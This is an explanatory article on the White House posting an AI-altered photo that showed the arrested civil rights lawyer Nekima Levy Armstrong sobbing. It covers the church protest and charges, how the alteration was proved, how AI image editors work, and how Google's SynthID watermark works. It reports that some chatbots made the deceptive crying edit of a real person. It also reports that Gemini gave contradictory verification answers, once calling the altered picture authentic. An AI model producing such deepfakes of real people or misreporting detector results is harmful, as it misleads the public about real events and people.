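# The White House's AI-altered image of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest

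## The church protest, the arrest and the charges

On 22 January 2026 federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had interrupted a church service in St. Paul four days earlier. The X account of Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. Later that day the White House account posted a realistic altered version, not labelled as altered, in which she appears to sob. Brook and Raza reported in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (2026) that she does not appear to cry at any point in the arrest video her husband filmed. The government was prosecuting Levy Armstrong when it posted the altered image.

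AI image editing uses a generative model (a program that produces new images from patterns it has learned in old ones) to change part of a picture while keeping the rest nearly the same. The user usually describes the change in writing. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made or changed with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A meme is a picture, clip or phrase that people copy, rework and share online, usually to joke or mock.

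### Minnesota in January 2026

Operation Metro Surge was the Trump administration's immigration enforcement campaign in Minnesota. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security that finds, detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, carried out much of it. In late January, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in the state, wrote of "thousands of law-enforcement officers in town". Slate's *What We Can Learn From Trump's Continued Obsession With Punishing Minnesota* describes agents arresting a five-year-old with an active asylum case and pulling a disabled woman from her car on the way to a doctor. Minnesota challenged the operation under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. A district judge rejected the challenge. Orpett, Columbus and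 colleagues discussed the ruling in *The Trials of the Trump Administration, Feb. 6* (2026).

On 7 January an ICE agent, whom The Advocate names as Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. One Associated Press report wrongly attributes her death to Border Patrol officers. It also attributes to them the death of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents killed in Minnesota, but reports conflict on which agency's officers shot him. The circumstances of Good's death are also disputed. A federal agent investigating the church protest wrote that Good had assaulted an immigration officer, while the protesters entered the church demanding justice for her.

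Levy Armstrong was 49 and had been a public figure in Minneapolis for more than a decade. She taught law at the University of St. Thomas from 2003 to 2016, led the Minneapolis chapter of the NAACP, the national civil rights organisation, in 2015 and 2016, and finished fifth in the 2017 race for mayor. She is also a reverend, and in the mid-2010s she preached every other month at a Minneapolis church. She had taken part in disruptive protests before. She was charged over a 2014 demonstration in the Mall of America, but a judge dismissed the charges. In 2015 police arrested her during a blockade of an interstate highway after officers killed Jamar Clark, and in 2020 she led about a hundred people to the home of the city's police union chief.

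### The protest at Cities Church

The protesters chose Cities Church, a Southern Baptist congregation on Summit Avenue in St. Paul, because of one of its pastors, David Easterwood. Vladeck's *205. Chief Judge Schiltz and the Department of Justice* identifies Easterwood as the head of ICE's St. Paul field office, while the protesters gave his title as acting field office director.

The fullest account of what happened on 18 January comes from the prosecution. *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint*, by Timothy Gerber, sets out the evidence that the government put before a judge two days later. Gerber is a special agent in Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, the agency that the protest was aimed at. An affidavit of this kind only has to show grounds for an arrest, so it shouldn't be expected to give the defendants' side. But Gerber drew heavily on livestreams that people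 at the protest had made, and much of the sequence of events is not in serious doubt.

The group met at about 10 a.m. in a supermarket car park. A flyer on Levy Armstrong's Instagram account had advertised the meeting as "Operation Pullup". She told a livestreamer that the method was to show up unexpectedly at a key location and "disrupt business as usual". The target stayed secret from the online audience. Levy Armstrong told people not to sit together in the church, and asked anyone dressed recognisably as an activist to stay out of the first wave. Chauntyll Allen, an elected member of the St. Paul school board, led chants and told the drivers to stay bumper to bumper.

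About 30 to 40 people entered the church at around 10:30, during the service. A woman interrupted the sermon, saying "Excuse me, pastor", and protesters began blowing whistles and shouting "ICE out", "Justice for Renee Good" and "Hands up, don't shoot". William Kelly, who posts online as DaWokeFarmer, yelled that the building was "the house of the devil". Levy Armstrong said in an interview inside the church that its leaders could not "pretend to be a house of God" while sheltering a man who directed ICE agents. The former CNN anchor Don Lemon, now an independent journalist, was broadcasting live and questioned a pastor (not Easterwood), who called the interruption shameful and asked Lemon to leave unless he had come to worship. The St. Paul police received calls at about 10:40. Shortly after officers arrived, they saw protesters leaving the building for the driveway, where the chanting continued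 for another half hour.

The congregation's experience is harder to establish. Witnesses told investigators that protesters filled the church's narrow aisles, so about fifty people at the front could not get out, and that other protesters blocked the stairs to the rooms where the children were. One worshipper feared that the protesters had guns under their jackets and, in the noise, could make out only the word "shoot". Another thought of a mass shooting. A woman ran out through a side door, slipped and broke her arm. According to CBN News, a Christian broadcaster, the affidavit also contains a claim that activists told children their parents were "Nazis" who would burn in Hell.

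*Minnesota FACE Off* (Bower, Columbus and Edwards, 2026), a legal analysis for the site Lawfare, compares two accounts of the protest. In one, peaceful protesters briefly interrupted a service to draw attention to a pastor's other job, and two journalists were there to report it. In the other, which the Justice Department advanced, a mob carried out a "takeover-style attack" and left churchgoers afraid for their lives. The recordings support much of the second account. The protesters had planned the action, the service ended early, and Gerber described a female parishioner holding two toddlers in a corner with what looked like fear on her face. The recordings give weaker support to the claim that protesters trapped people, a distinction that later mattered a great deal in court. In Gerber's summary of the footage, parishioners left through several doors, and the most specific reports of blocked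 aisles and stairs come from interviews.

Few religious leaders defended the protest. In a statement on 20 January, Cities Church accused the protesters of accosting its members and frightening children. Prominent evangelicals, including Franklin Graham and the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, condemned the protesters. Mariann Budde, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, who opposes ICE's tactics, also voiced concern. President Trump called the protesters "agitators and insurrectionists" and wanted them in jail or out of the country.

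### The two laws

Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, announced a federal investigation within hours. It led to two statutes.

The first is the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, or FACE Act (18 U.S.C. 248), which Congress passed in 1994 in response to violence and blockades at abortion clinics. Senator Orrin Hatch, who opposed the bill, proposed adding places of worship to complicate it, and Senator Edward Kennedy accepted the addition. That provision makes it a crime to use force, the threat of force or physical obstruction to injure, intimidate or interfere with someone exercising religious freedom at a place of worship. Under the act, obstructing means making the way in or out impassable, or unreasonably difficult or hazardous. Interfering means restricting a person's freedom of movement, and intimidating means putting someone in reasonable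 fear of bodily harm. Shouting down a sermon does not obviously meet any of these definitions. For a first offence, the maximum sentence is six months for purely nonviolent obstruction, one year in other cases without injury, and ten years if the offender causes bodily injury.

Bower and colleagues knew of no earlier criminal prosecution under the worship provision. Prosecutors had normally used another law, which covers attacks on religious property and worshippers but requires force or a threat of force. Jessica West, a law professor at Mitchell Hamline in St. Paul, called using the FACE Act here "quite a stretch" in *3 arrested after St. Paul church protest released from jail* (Gottfried, 2026).

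The second statute, conspiracy against rights (18 U.S.C. 241), dates from 1870, when Congress was trying to stop organised violence against Black citizens after the Civil War. It prohibits agreeing to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" people in the exercise of a right that the Constitution or federal law secures. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove the agreement and the intent, but not that anyone's rights were violated. Federal courts in Minnesota tell jurors that the statute's verbs cover any conduct meant to prevent other people from acting freely.

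### From the warrants to the release

On 20 January the government asked Douglas Micko, the magistrate judge on duty, for warrants against eight people under both statutes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emergency Petition for Writ of Mandamus or Issuance of Arrest Warrants* (2026), Micko found probable cause, the standard for an arrest, against three of the eight, and only for conspiracy. He refused warrants for the other five, including Lemon and his producer. Metro Weekly (2026) dates the refusal of the charge against Lemon to 22 January, but the petition and Schiltz's letters about the case date Micko's decision to 20 January.

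On the day of her arrest, Levy Armstrong faced one charge, conspiracy against rights. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Detention Hearing or Bail Required for Two Women Charged* (2026), a legal blog's long extract from a ruling of 23 January, shows that the judge listed only that charge. The Standing for Freedom Center's *Feds Arrest Three in St. Paul Church Invasion*, from a Christian advocacy site, says all three people arrested faced FACE Act charges as well. The confusion comes from the court papers. Prosecutors put both offences in the complaint, but Micko crossed out the FACE Act language on the warrants for Levy Armstrong and Allen and wrote that there was no probable cause for it. The conspiracy charge still mentions the Act because prosecutors named it as the law that secures the right to worship undisturbed.

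The charges against Kelly are slightly less clear. Micko's March order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Modify Conditions of Release* (2026), lists both offences as the charges in the complaint against Kelly. That matches the complaint as prosecutors filed it, but according to the department's petition, Micko approved only the conspiracy charge for all three.

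The department complained that Micko published no reasons, but the wording of the two laws suggests one. Gerber had a lot of evidence of a plan, with a meeting point, instructions and a convoy, but less evidence that any particular person had blocked an exit or threatened violence. Dhillon offered a different explanation on television, pointing out that Micko's wife worked for Minnesota's Democratic attorney general.

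Agents from Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI made the arrests on Thursday 22 January. According to Apel's *First arrests made following St. Paul church attack; 'more to come'*, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced Levy Armstrong's arrest on social media that morning and Allen's minutes later, and Kelly's followed at 1 p.m. *'When Life Gives You Lemons'* (Bower, Columbus and Edwards, 2026) reports that Levy Armstrong's lawyer said she had offered to turn herself in and the government had refused. The White House claimed in its caption to the altered image that she had orchestrated "church riots". Nobody had charged her with rioting, and Micko had already turned down the charge that involved force or obstruction.

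Levy Armstrong was in custody when the White House posted the image. Micko had ordered her and Allen released that afternoon on conditions that included staying away from the church and witnesses. He put the order on hold so prosecutors could contest it, and both women spent the night in the Sherburne County jail. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for Review or Reconsideration of Order Setting Conditions of Release* (2026), the government argued that they were dangerous and likely to flee, since both had "fled their local residences" for local hotels. Agents watching Levy Armstrong the day before had seen her roll through stop signs and drive the wrong way down a hotel alley. The women replied that they had moved because their home addresses were circulating and they were getting death threats.

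Judge Laura Provinzino sided with them on Friday 23 January. She held that the charge was not a crime of violence, because a conspiracy to intimidate does not require physical force, and that it did not involve a minor victim as the bail law uses the term. She called the evidence of flight "simply speculative" because the women had deep ties to Minnesota and were staying at a hotel federal agents already knew about. She ordered them to surrender their passports but rejected the government's request for a $10,000 bond, and both left jail early that afternoon. Kelly got out a few hours later on the order of another magistrate judge.

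The same day, the government asked the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, for the five missing warrants. It had already asked Schiltz to overrule Micko, but Schiltz had put off a decision until he could consult his fellow judges, because none of them could remember such a request. In its petition, the Justice Department warned of another attack on the church that Sunday. Schiltz answered that there was "absolutely no emergency", and that the worst allegation against any of the five was yelling horrible things at churchgoers. The appeals court turned the government down within hours. One of the three judges, Steven Grasz, a Trump appointee, thought that the evidence clearly justified all five arrests, but agreed that prosecutors had another way to get the warrants. They could go to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to indict. On 29 January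 a grand jury indicted Levy Armstrong, Lemon and seven others under both statutes, including the one that Micko had crossed out.

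## The original photograph and what was changed in it

### The arrest at the hotel

Levy Armstrong spent the night before her arrest at the Aloft Hotel in downtown Minneapolis with Chauntyll Allen and Allen's wife, Satara Strong-Allen. She knew that arrests were likely. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Feds arrest activists involved in St. Paul church disruption* (2026), she recalled that Noem had promised them "within hours" on television on 20 January. After her release, she told CNN that her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, had asked the U.S. Marshals on 21 January whether there was a warrant for her, and they told him there was none on file. The interview survives as a machine transcript, GoTranscript's *Activist recounts surveillance, arrest, and church protest dispute*. She said she stayed at the hotel because it was eight minutes from the federal courthouse, so she could turn herself in quickly,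 and because agents would have no reason to break down the doors of the women's homes.

At about 2 a.m. on 22 January, Strong-Allen had just left Levy Armstrong's room when a federal agent ran out of the room across the corridor and tackled her, mistaking her for Levy Armstrong. Strong-Allen is about six inches shorter and fifteen years younger. According to Raw Story's *'Y'all are just incompetent'* (2026), a reprint of a Minnesota Reformer article, she suffered a concussion, and agents held her for hours after she told them who she was. These details come from interviews the two women gave ten months later, but Kushner described the same mistake to the Star Tribune on the day it happened.

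Kushner then tried to arrange for Levy Armstrong to surrender at the courthouse. By his account in the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Federal Officials Broke Surrender Agreement in Arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong* (2026), the U.S. attorney, Dan Rosen, first accepted the plan but later told him that agents would arrest her at the hotel instead. Levy Armstrong attributed the reversal to someone "higher up in Washington" and believed that officials wanted a show because Vice President JD Vance was about to visit the city. She was guessing at the motive, but the government did choose to arrest her at the hotel, and an agent recorded the arrest.

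Her husband, Marques Armstrong, also recorded the arrest. In his video, which runs for more than seven minutes, she asks the approaching agents to treat her with dignity and respect. One agent tells her they have to handcuff her, while another holds up a phone. She asks the agent with the phone why he is recording and asks him to stop. "I don't want to be a trophy for MAGA," she says in the clip CNN broadcast, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Armstrong disputes affidavit, calls church protest peaceful*. The agent replies, "It's not going to be on Twitter." He also tells her, "We don't want to create a false narrative," Brook and Raza reported. She calls the arrest a significant abuse of power, and he answers that he isn't there for a political debate. The agents then lead her to a government vehicle.

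Levy Armstrong later said that the man was from the FBI and had told her someone asked him to make the recording. He may well have believed his promise to keep it off Twitter, since other people probably decided how to use the footage. Mediaite's *Woman In AI-Altered Image Posted By White House* judged from the camera angle that both published pictures were stills from a video shot by one of the arresting agents. If so, images from the footage were on X, as Twitter is now called, that same morning.

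### The posts on X

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest on X at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time (8:28 in Minneapolis). Noem's account posted the original photograph at 10:21 and the White House posted the altered image at 10:54, according to The Journal's *FACT FOCUS* (2026), an Associated Press fact check. Thompson's *Fact Check* (2026) gives the same times for both images.

The two posts went up about half an hour apart, though some accounts loosely describe the gap as hours. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and the two numbers that Thompson printed correspond to 10:21:45 and 10:54:10, a difference of 32 minutes and 25 seconds. The New York Times, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also put the gap at roughly half an hour.

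Noem wrote that Levy Armstrong "played a key role in orchestrating the Church Riots in St. Paul" and correctly named the charge as 18 U.S.C. 241, conspiracy against rights. Above the altered image, the White House wrote "WE DO NOT TOLERATE ATTACKS ON PLACES OF WORSHIP", a line Bondi had used that morning. *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (The Intercept, 2026) searched for both pictures with several image search engines. The earliest copies it found of the original were in two posts by Noem, and the earliest it found of the altered image was the White House's own. Search engines miss a great deal, particularly in private chats, so this is only moderate evidence that the White House made the altered image rather than finding it.

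Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, then shared Noem's post of the original photograph. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reported that Vance reposted the altered image. Noem also posted pictures of Allen and Kelly, but the White House altered only Levy Armstrong's.

Levy Armstrong heard about the picture from her husband that evening, while she was in custody. His video did not come out until Friday 23 January, so for the first day anyone who doubted the tears had to rely on the original photograph and on people who had been there. Kushner, who was at the arrest, told reporters that she had been "completely calm and composed and rational". Marques Armstrong told Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, that his wife had stood "fierce" and "strong". Both men were on her side, but the video later supported their accounts. It runs from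 the handcuffing to the vehicle, so it should include the moment in the photograph.

### The two pictures compared

Side by side, the two pictures match in almost everything except Levy Armstrong's head and the added text.

| Feature | Original photograph | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Calm, almost blank | Mouth open as if sobbing, brows furrowed |
| Tears | None | Running down her cheeks |
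| Skin | Natural tone for the light in the room | Appears darker |
| Hair | As filmed | Appears slightly different in places |
| Posture | Upright, arms behind her back | Same |
| Arresting agent | Badge around the neck, pixelated blur over the face | Same, including the blur |
| Background | Lights showing through a curtain to the left of her head | Same |
| Text | None | Large caption and the White House's name |

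The Associated Press noted that the agent's badge hangs in the same position in both pictures and that the lights behind the curtain are identical. Thompson overlaid the two pictures with a verification tool and found that the agent's body and the background lined up as well. Because people move between frames, these matches rule out the innocent explanation that the White House used another frame from a moment when she was crying.

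Noem's account posted the photograph with the agent's face blurred, hiding his identity, and the same blur appears in the White House's version, which changed the face of the woman he was arresting. Whoever made the altered image must therefore have started from the blurred picture, not the raw footage. They could have taken it from Noem's post or received the file earlier from Homeland Security, so the half-hour between the posts doesn't tell us how long the alteration took.

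NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* described the altered image as highly realistic, with no visible watermark or other sign of editing, and noted that the change was apparent only next to the version Homeland Security had posted. If Noem's account had not posted the original first, the earliest public evidence that the tears were fake would have been statements from Levy Armstrong's lawyer and husband.

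### The caption

The text on the altered image read "ARRESTED FAR-LEFT AGITATOR NEKIMA LEVY ARMSTRONG FOR ORCHESTRATING CHURCH RIOTS IN MINNESOTA". Some of that was true, since agents had arrested her and the protest took place in Minnesota.

"Far-left" is a political label that can't be confirmed or refuted from any record. "Agitator" is hostile, and Trump had called the protesters that, but the word's plain meaning, someone who stirs people up for a cause, is not far from how Levy Armstrong herself talked about disrupting business as usual.

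The flyer and the instructions in Gerber's affidavit support a leading role for Levy Armstrong, but the affidavit treats Allen as a leader too, and Strong-Allen also helped to organise the protest. Noem and Bondi had both written that Levy Armstrong played "a key role". The White House dropped that qualification and wrote "orchestrating", which presented her as the sole organiser.

The caption was wrong to say "church riots". There had been one protest at one church, so the plural was false, although Noem had used it too. Federal law defines a riot as a public disturbance in which someone in a group of three or more commits violence, or threatens it and could carry out the threat at once, putting people or property in clear danger. The protest frightened worshippers, but the woman who broke her arm had slipped, and Levy Armstrong called the protest nonviolent. The caption was also worded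 like an arrest notice. After "arrested" and "for", readers expect the offence, and her warrant named only conspiracy. That makes it hard to defend "riots" as a loose term for any rowdy scene.

### How AI image editing works

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that someone had probably edited the picture with AI, although it was not clear how. A skilled retoucher could have painted the tears by hand, but with an AI editor, anyone can alter a photograph by typing a sentence. The New York Times asked two AI models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, to alter Noem's picture and got images nearly identical to the White House's.

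Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, write the process as a short formula:

edited picture = M(source picture, instruction)

Many current AI image editors are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. When such a model edits a photograph, the instruction steers each step towards the requested change, such as a crying face, while the source photograph steers it back towards the original. Other editors generate the picture differently but also take an instruction and a source picture as inputs.

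An AI image editor can redraw only a region the user marks, such as the face, and copy the rest unchanged. More often, the user types a request and the model regenerates the whole image. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026), a test of one of Google's editors, describes this as conditional generation, meaning that the model makes a new picture based on the old one. The agent's badge and the curtain in the altered image may therefore be copies of the original pixels or very accurate redrawings.

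Redrawing is never exact. *PICABench* (2025) measures how far editors disturb the parts of a picture that they were supposed to leave alone. It takes the pixels outside the edited area, averages the squared differences between the two versions (the mean squared error, or MSE) and converts the result to decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The 255 is the highest brightness value in an ordinary digital image. A perfect copy would have no error and an infinite score. Nano Banana Pro, the Google editor available when the White House posted its picture, scored between about 22 and 27 decibels in every category of edit but one, where it did far worse. Scores in that range correspond to a typical difference of 12 to 20 brightness levels per pixel. The benchmark includes hard edits involving light and shadow, so changing an expression might alter the rest of the picture less. Even so, two backgrounds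 can look the same and have different values at almost every pixel. *Banana100* (2026) documents the same weakness, with quality declining as Nano Banana Pro repeatedly copies a picture, up to a hundred times.

Other unrequested changes are large enough to see. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors, including the first Nano Banana, on photographs of celebrities, with four successive instructions for each photograph. Across roughly a million images, the editors made about 25 extra changes for every 100 instructions. These most often affected hair, and several models changed its colour when the instruction mentioned only the style. Small differences in Levy Armstrong's hair are therefore unsurprising if an AI editor redrew her head. The study is weaker evidence about the rest of her face, because it left out facial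 expressions, which Nair and colleagues considered too subtle to score reliably, and did not track skin tone.

These tools are also changing quickly. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) compares more than twenty editors, including Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Qwen-Image-3.0. Error rates from tests of older models are a rough guide to the tools available in January and a worse guide to those in use by the end of the year.

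### Was the darker skin deliberate?

The Times wrote that Levy Armstrong's skin "appears to have been darkened". The digital rights group EFF stated this as fact and interpreted it as deliberate and racial, as many critics did. Someone could have darkened her skin deliberately, either by asking the model to do it or by editing the face afterwards in ordinary photo software. Or someone could have asked only for tears, and the model could have changed the shading when it redrew the face. A crying face has deeper creases and wet patches, and a model that has learned to associate distress with dramatic lighting might add shadow.

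Seo and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often image editors change skin tone without being asked. They put 84 portraits, balanced by race, sex and age, through three editors using twenty instructions, which produced 5,040 results. The instructions asked for changes such as making the person look like a doctor or a cleaner, or adding a wheelchair, and never mentioned skin. AI evaluators judged that skin had become lighter in 62 to 71 per cent of the results, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for portraits of Black and Indian people, compared with 44 per cent for white people.

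Unrequested changes in skin tone are common, so the change in the altered image could have been accidental. But unrequested changes mostly go in the opposite direction, which counts somewhat against an accident.

I would not put much weight on it, though.

The study tested three editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, and did not cover Gemini or Grok. None of the instructions asked for tears. Human raters who looked at a sample of the same results saw a much smaller shift than the AI evaluators did. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 means much lighter, their averages for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22. With an average shift that small, it is not very surprising for a single picture to come out darker.

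Observers saw the darkening on Levy Armstrong but not on the curtain or the agent, which suggests that her face was redrawn or retouched. If the whole frame had darkened, the likely cause would have been a general adjustment of tone or the compression that X applies to uploads. The unchanged background doesn't show what the person who altered the image asked for.

The public evidence does not show whether the darkening was intended. The instruction given to the AI editor would probably make this clear. Without it, someone could give Noem's photograph to the same editor a few hundred times, ask only for tears, and count how often the skin came out darker. That test would require knowing which editor the White House used, which its press office did not say when reporters asked about the picture.

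## How the alteration was proved, and why the tool is still uncertain

Nobody outside the White House has identified the software used to alter the image. This does not cast doubt on the alteration itself, which is firmly established.

### Proof of the alteration

The matching badge, curtain lights and blur indicate that the two pictures are versions of one photograph. Hany Farid also overlaid them and concluded that someone had manipulated the White House's version, according to *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. A match alone can't show which picture is false, because someone could in principle remove the tears from a photograph of a crying woman. The other evidence is useful mainly because it rules that out.

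The Department of Homeland Security also used the calm version in its press release about the arrest, as Ars Technica noted in *White House alters arrest photo of ICE protester*. Noem ran the department, so the release is not independent of her post. But the department was helping to publicise a criminal case against Levy Armstrong and had no obvious reason to make her look more dignified than she was.

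Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, denied that she had cried. A defence lawyer's word for a client carries limited weight, but Kushner also told the Associated Press that a video would soon support him, which would have been a foolish promise if she had sobbed. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released the video herself. It is the best evidence of how she behaved, because seven minutes of calm footage rule out tears that a single photograph could have missed.

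The New York Times checked both pictures without relying on anyone who had been at the hotel. It ran them through Resemble.AI, a commercial detection program, according to a passage that EFF quotes. The program classed Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. Such programs make mistakes, so this result alone would be weak evidence, but the video also indicates that the White House's picture is the false one.

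Image searches traced the altered version back to the White House's post, which helps show who published it first but not whether it is false. A senior White House official then settled the matter by confirming the change to NBC News, according to Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026).

X users also attached a Community Note to the post. These notes are corrections or context written by users, which X shows under a post when raters who usually disagree find them helpful. The users wrote that someone had altered the photo to make Levy Armstrong "appear to be in distress" and pointed readers to Noem's post. They mistakenly called Noem the director of the department and added no new evidence, but their note had the advantage of appearing directly under the picture, which had drawn about 2.5 million views by Thursday afternoon.

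### The Intercept's three tests

On the day of the arrest, The Intercept tried to find out whether the White House had used Google's AI, as it describes in *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026). It used Google's detector for SynthID, the company's invisible watermark for AI output. Google was telling the public to check pictures by uploading them to its chatbot, Gemini, and asking.

The reporters uploaded three files: the White House's image as saved from X, a copy they had cropped and re-encoded to see whether a watermark would survive, and Noem's photograph. Gemini's reply cited SynthID and called the first two "likely generated or modified with Google AI". It also referred to technical markers showing that someone had used Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", and it identified Noem's photograph as the apparent original. The Intercept reported that the White House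 had used Google's AI.

A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company could not reproduce the result, asked for their files, and then asked whether they could reproduce it themselves. When they tried again, Gemini's reply did not mention SynthID, although they had asked for it by name. The reply called the White House's image "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which was true only of the other picture. On a third attempt less than an hour later, Gemini's reply cited SynthID again, but now with the conclusion that "this image was not made with Google AI" and a caveat that the tool could not rule out other companies' products.

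Google never explained the contradiction. Katelin Jabbari, a Google communications manager, repeatedly asked whether the reporters could get the first answer again, because nobody at Google had managed to. The company also wanted the exact wording of the first prompt, which the reporters had not saved, but they gave Google enough detail to look up the queries in its logs. Jabbari eventually replied, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." On 24 January The Intercept changed the text and headline of its original story to reflect the inconsistent results.

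All three tests went through the Gemini chatbot. Google had a dedicated tool, the SynthID Detector, but only selected testers could use it until October 2026 (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The difference matters because with Gemini, software checks the file for a watermark and then a language model writes the reply. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini looks for the watermark and also applies "its own reasoning". Either step can go wrong, and the user sees only the reply.

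The first reply seems to mix the two. A watermark can show that a picture came out of a Google tool, but not that someone used the tool to change a woman's expression. Gemini had received both versions of the picture by then, so the language model could have inferred the change by comparing them. The Intercept treated the reply as confirmation from Google that SynthID had found hidden watermarks, but its reporters had only a chatbot's description of a detector reading they could not see.

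Later tests give more reason to doubt the chatbot's answers. In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) uploaded one real and one AI-generated file to each of four Gemini chats, in different orders. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. It missed watermarks that were certainly there and reported them in photos and videos from an ordinary phone. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

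That fault does not explain the January answers well, because it would have made Gemini give the same answer about Noem's photograph and the White House's image, and its answers differed. But Schenk's test does show that the chatbot could be wrong about a file whose watermark was intact.

Gemini's second reply, which never mentioned SynthID, resembles a different, common failure. The British fact-checker Full Fact found in 2026 that two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II mission.

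### How SynthID marks a picture

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's technical account of the system, describe a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels so slightly that people don't notice. The decoder takes any picture and gives it a score for how likely it is to contain such a change. Training searches for the pair that makes the fewest mistakes:

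minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random alteration such as a crop. The function ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first ℓ term penalises the decoder for missing a watermark in an altered picture, and the second penalises it for finding one in an unmarked picture. E averages the penalties over many pictures and alterations. The final condition keeps d, the perceptible difference between the marked and unmarked picture, below a small limit, ε.

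After training, the engineers choose a cut-off score. A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms and more missed watermarks. The system can also abstain when the evidence is unclear.

The watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive changes that would remove a label attached to the file. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 common alterations. They set the cut-off so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. The table gives the share of watermarked pictures that the decoder detected.

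| Change to the picture | At random strength | At the harshest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Overlays, such as text | 100% | 100% |
| Lower quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| All 30 alterations | 99.98% | 99.72% |

A screenshot mostly just resizes and re-encodes an image, so it should do little harm to the watermark either. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that later in 2026 SynthID helped expose a hoax picture of Senator Mitch McConnell that people had screenshotted and passed between platforms. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* reports that Gemini still recognised a picture made with Google's AI after the reporter cropped it. This test covered only one picture, but it was done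 outside Google.

The figures in the table are Google's own, and they describe a partner variant, not the detector behind Gemini. If Gemini's detector performs about as well, the caption, X's compression and The Intercept's crop would rarely have hidden a real watermark, and false alarms would also have been rare. A decoder that works only from the pixels should give the same file the same score an hour later, unless Google changes the decoder in between. The contradiction therefore probably arose in the chatbot, so none of the three replies reliably shows whether the altered image carries a watermark. Google's staff had the files and never got a positive result. That is slight evidence against Google's AI being the source, but the company had an interest in the answer and published no direct reading from the detector.

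The detector could still be at fault if whoever made the altered image used Google's AI to produce a crying face and then pasted only the face into the original photograph. Only part of the picture would then carry the watermark, and Gowal and colleagues list such "fractional watermarks" among the problems that need more work. If the score was close to the cut-off, small differences in how Gemini processed the file could change the result.

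### What a result is worth

A negative result doesn't show that a picture is real. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's public portal recognises watermarks from only four companies (Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao). The portal carries a warning that it is "not a general AI detector". Heavy editing or compression can also weaken the signal. The EBU, the European association of public broadcasters, notes that people have built tools that they claim remove SynthID watermarks. A retoucher who painted the tears by hand would leave no AI watermark.

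The New York Times used Gemini and Grok to reproduce the altered image, but SynthID would mark only Gemini's output, because Grok's maker, xAI, is not in the scheme. The tool could also have been ChatGPT. Gizmodo found that ChatGPT and Gemini would make the crying edit, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, according to a summary in Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears*. OpenAI did not add SynthID to its pictures until May 2026, so a ChatGPT edit from January would also lack the watermark.

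Since October, anyone has been able to upload the White House's file directly to the portal, without going through the chatbot. A positive result would strongly suggest that Google's AI was used, while a negative one would leave Grok, ChatGPT and ordinary photo software as possibilities.

How far to trust a positive result depends partly on how common watermarks are among the pictures that people check. Google counts about a million checks a day, Rijo reports. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 2 per cent of those pictures carry a watermark, that the detector finds 99 per cent of the marked pictures, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest:

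- 20,000 marked pictures × 0.99 = 19,800 correct alarms
- 980,000 unmarked pictures × 0.01 = 9,800 false alarms
- 19,800 ÷ (19,800 + 9,800) ≈ 67 per cent

A third of the alarms would be wrong, even though the detector is right about 99 per cent of pictures. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 per cent, about 5 per cent of the alarms would be wrong.

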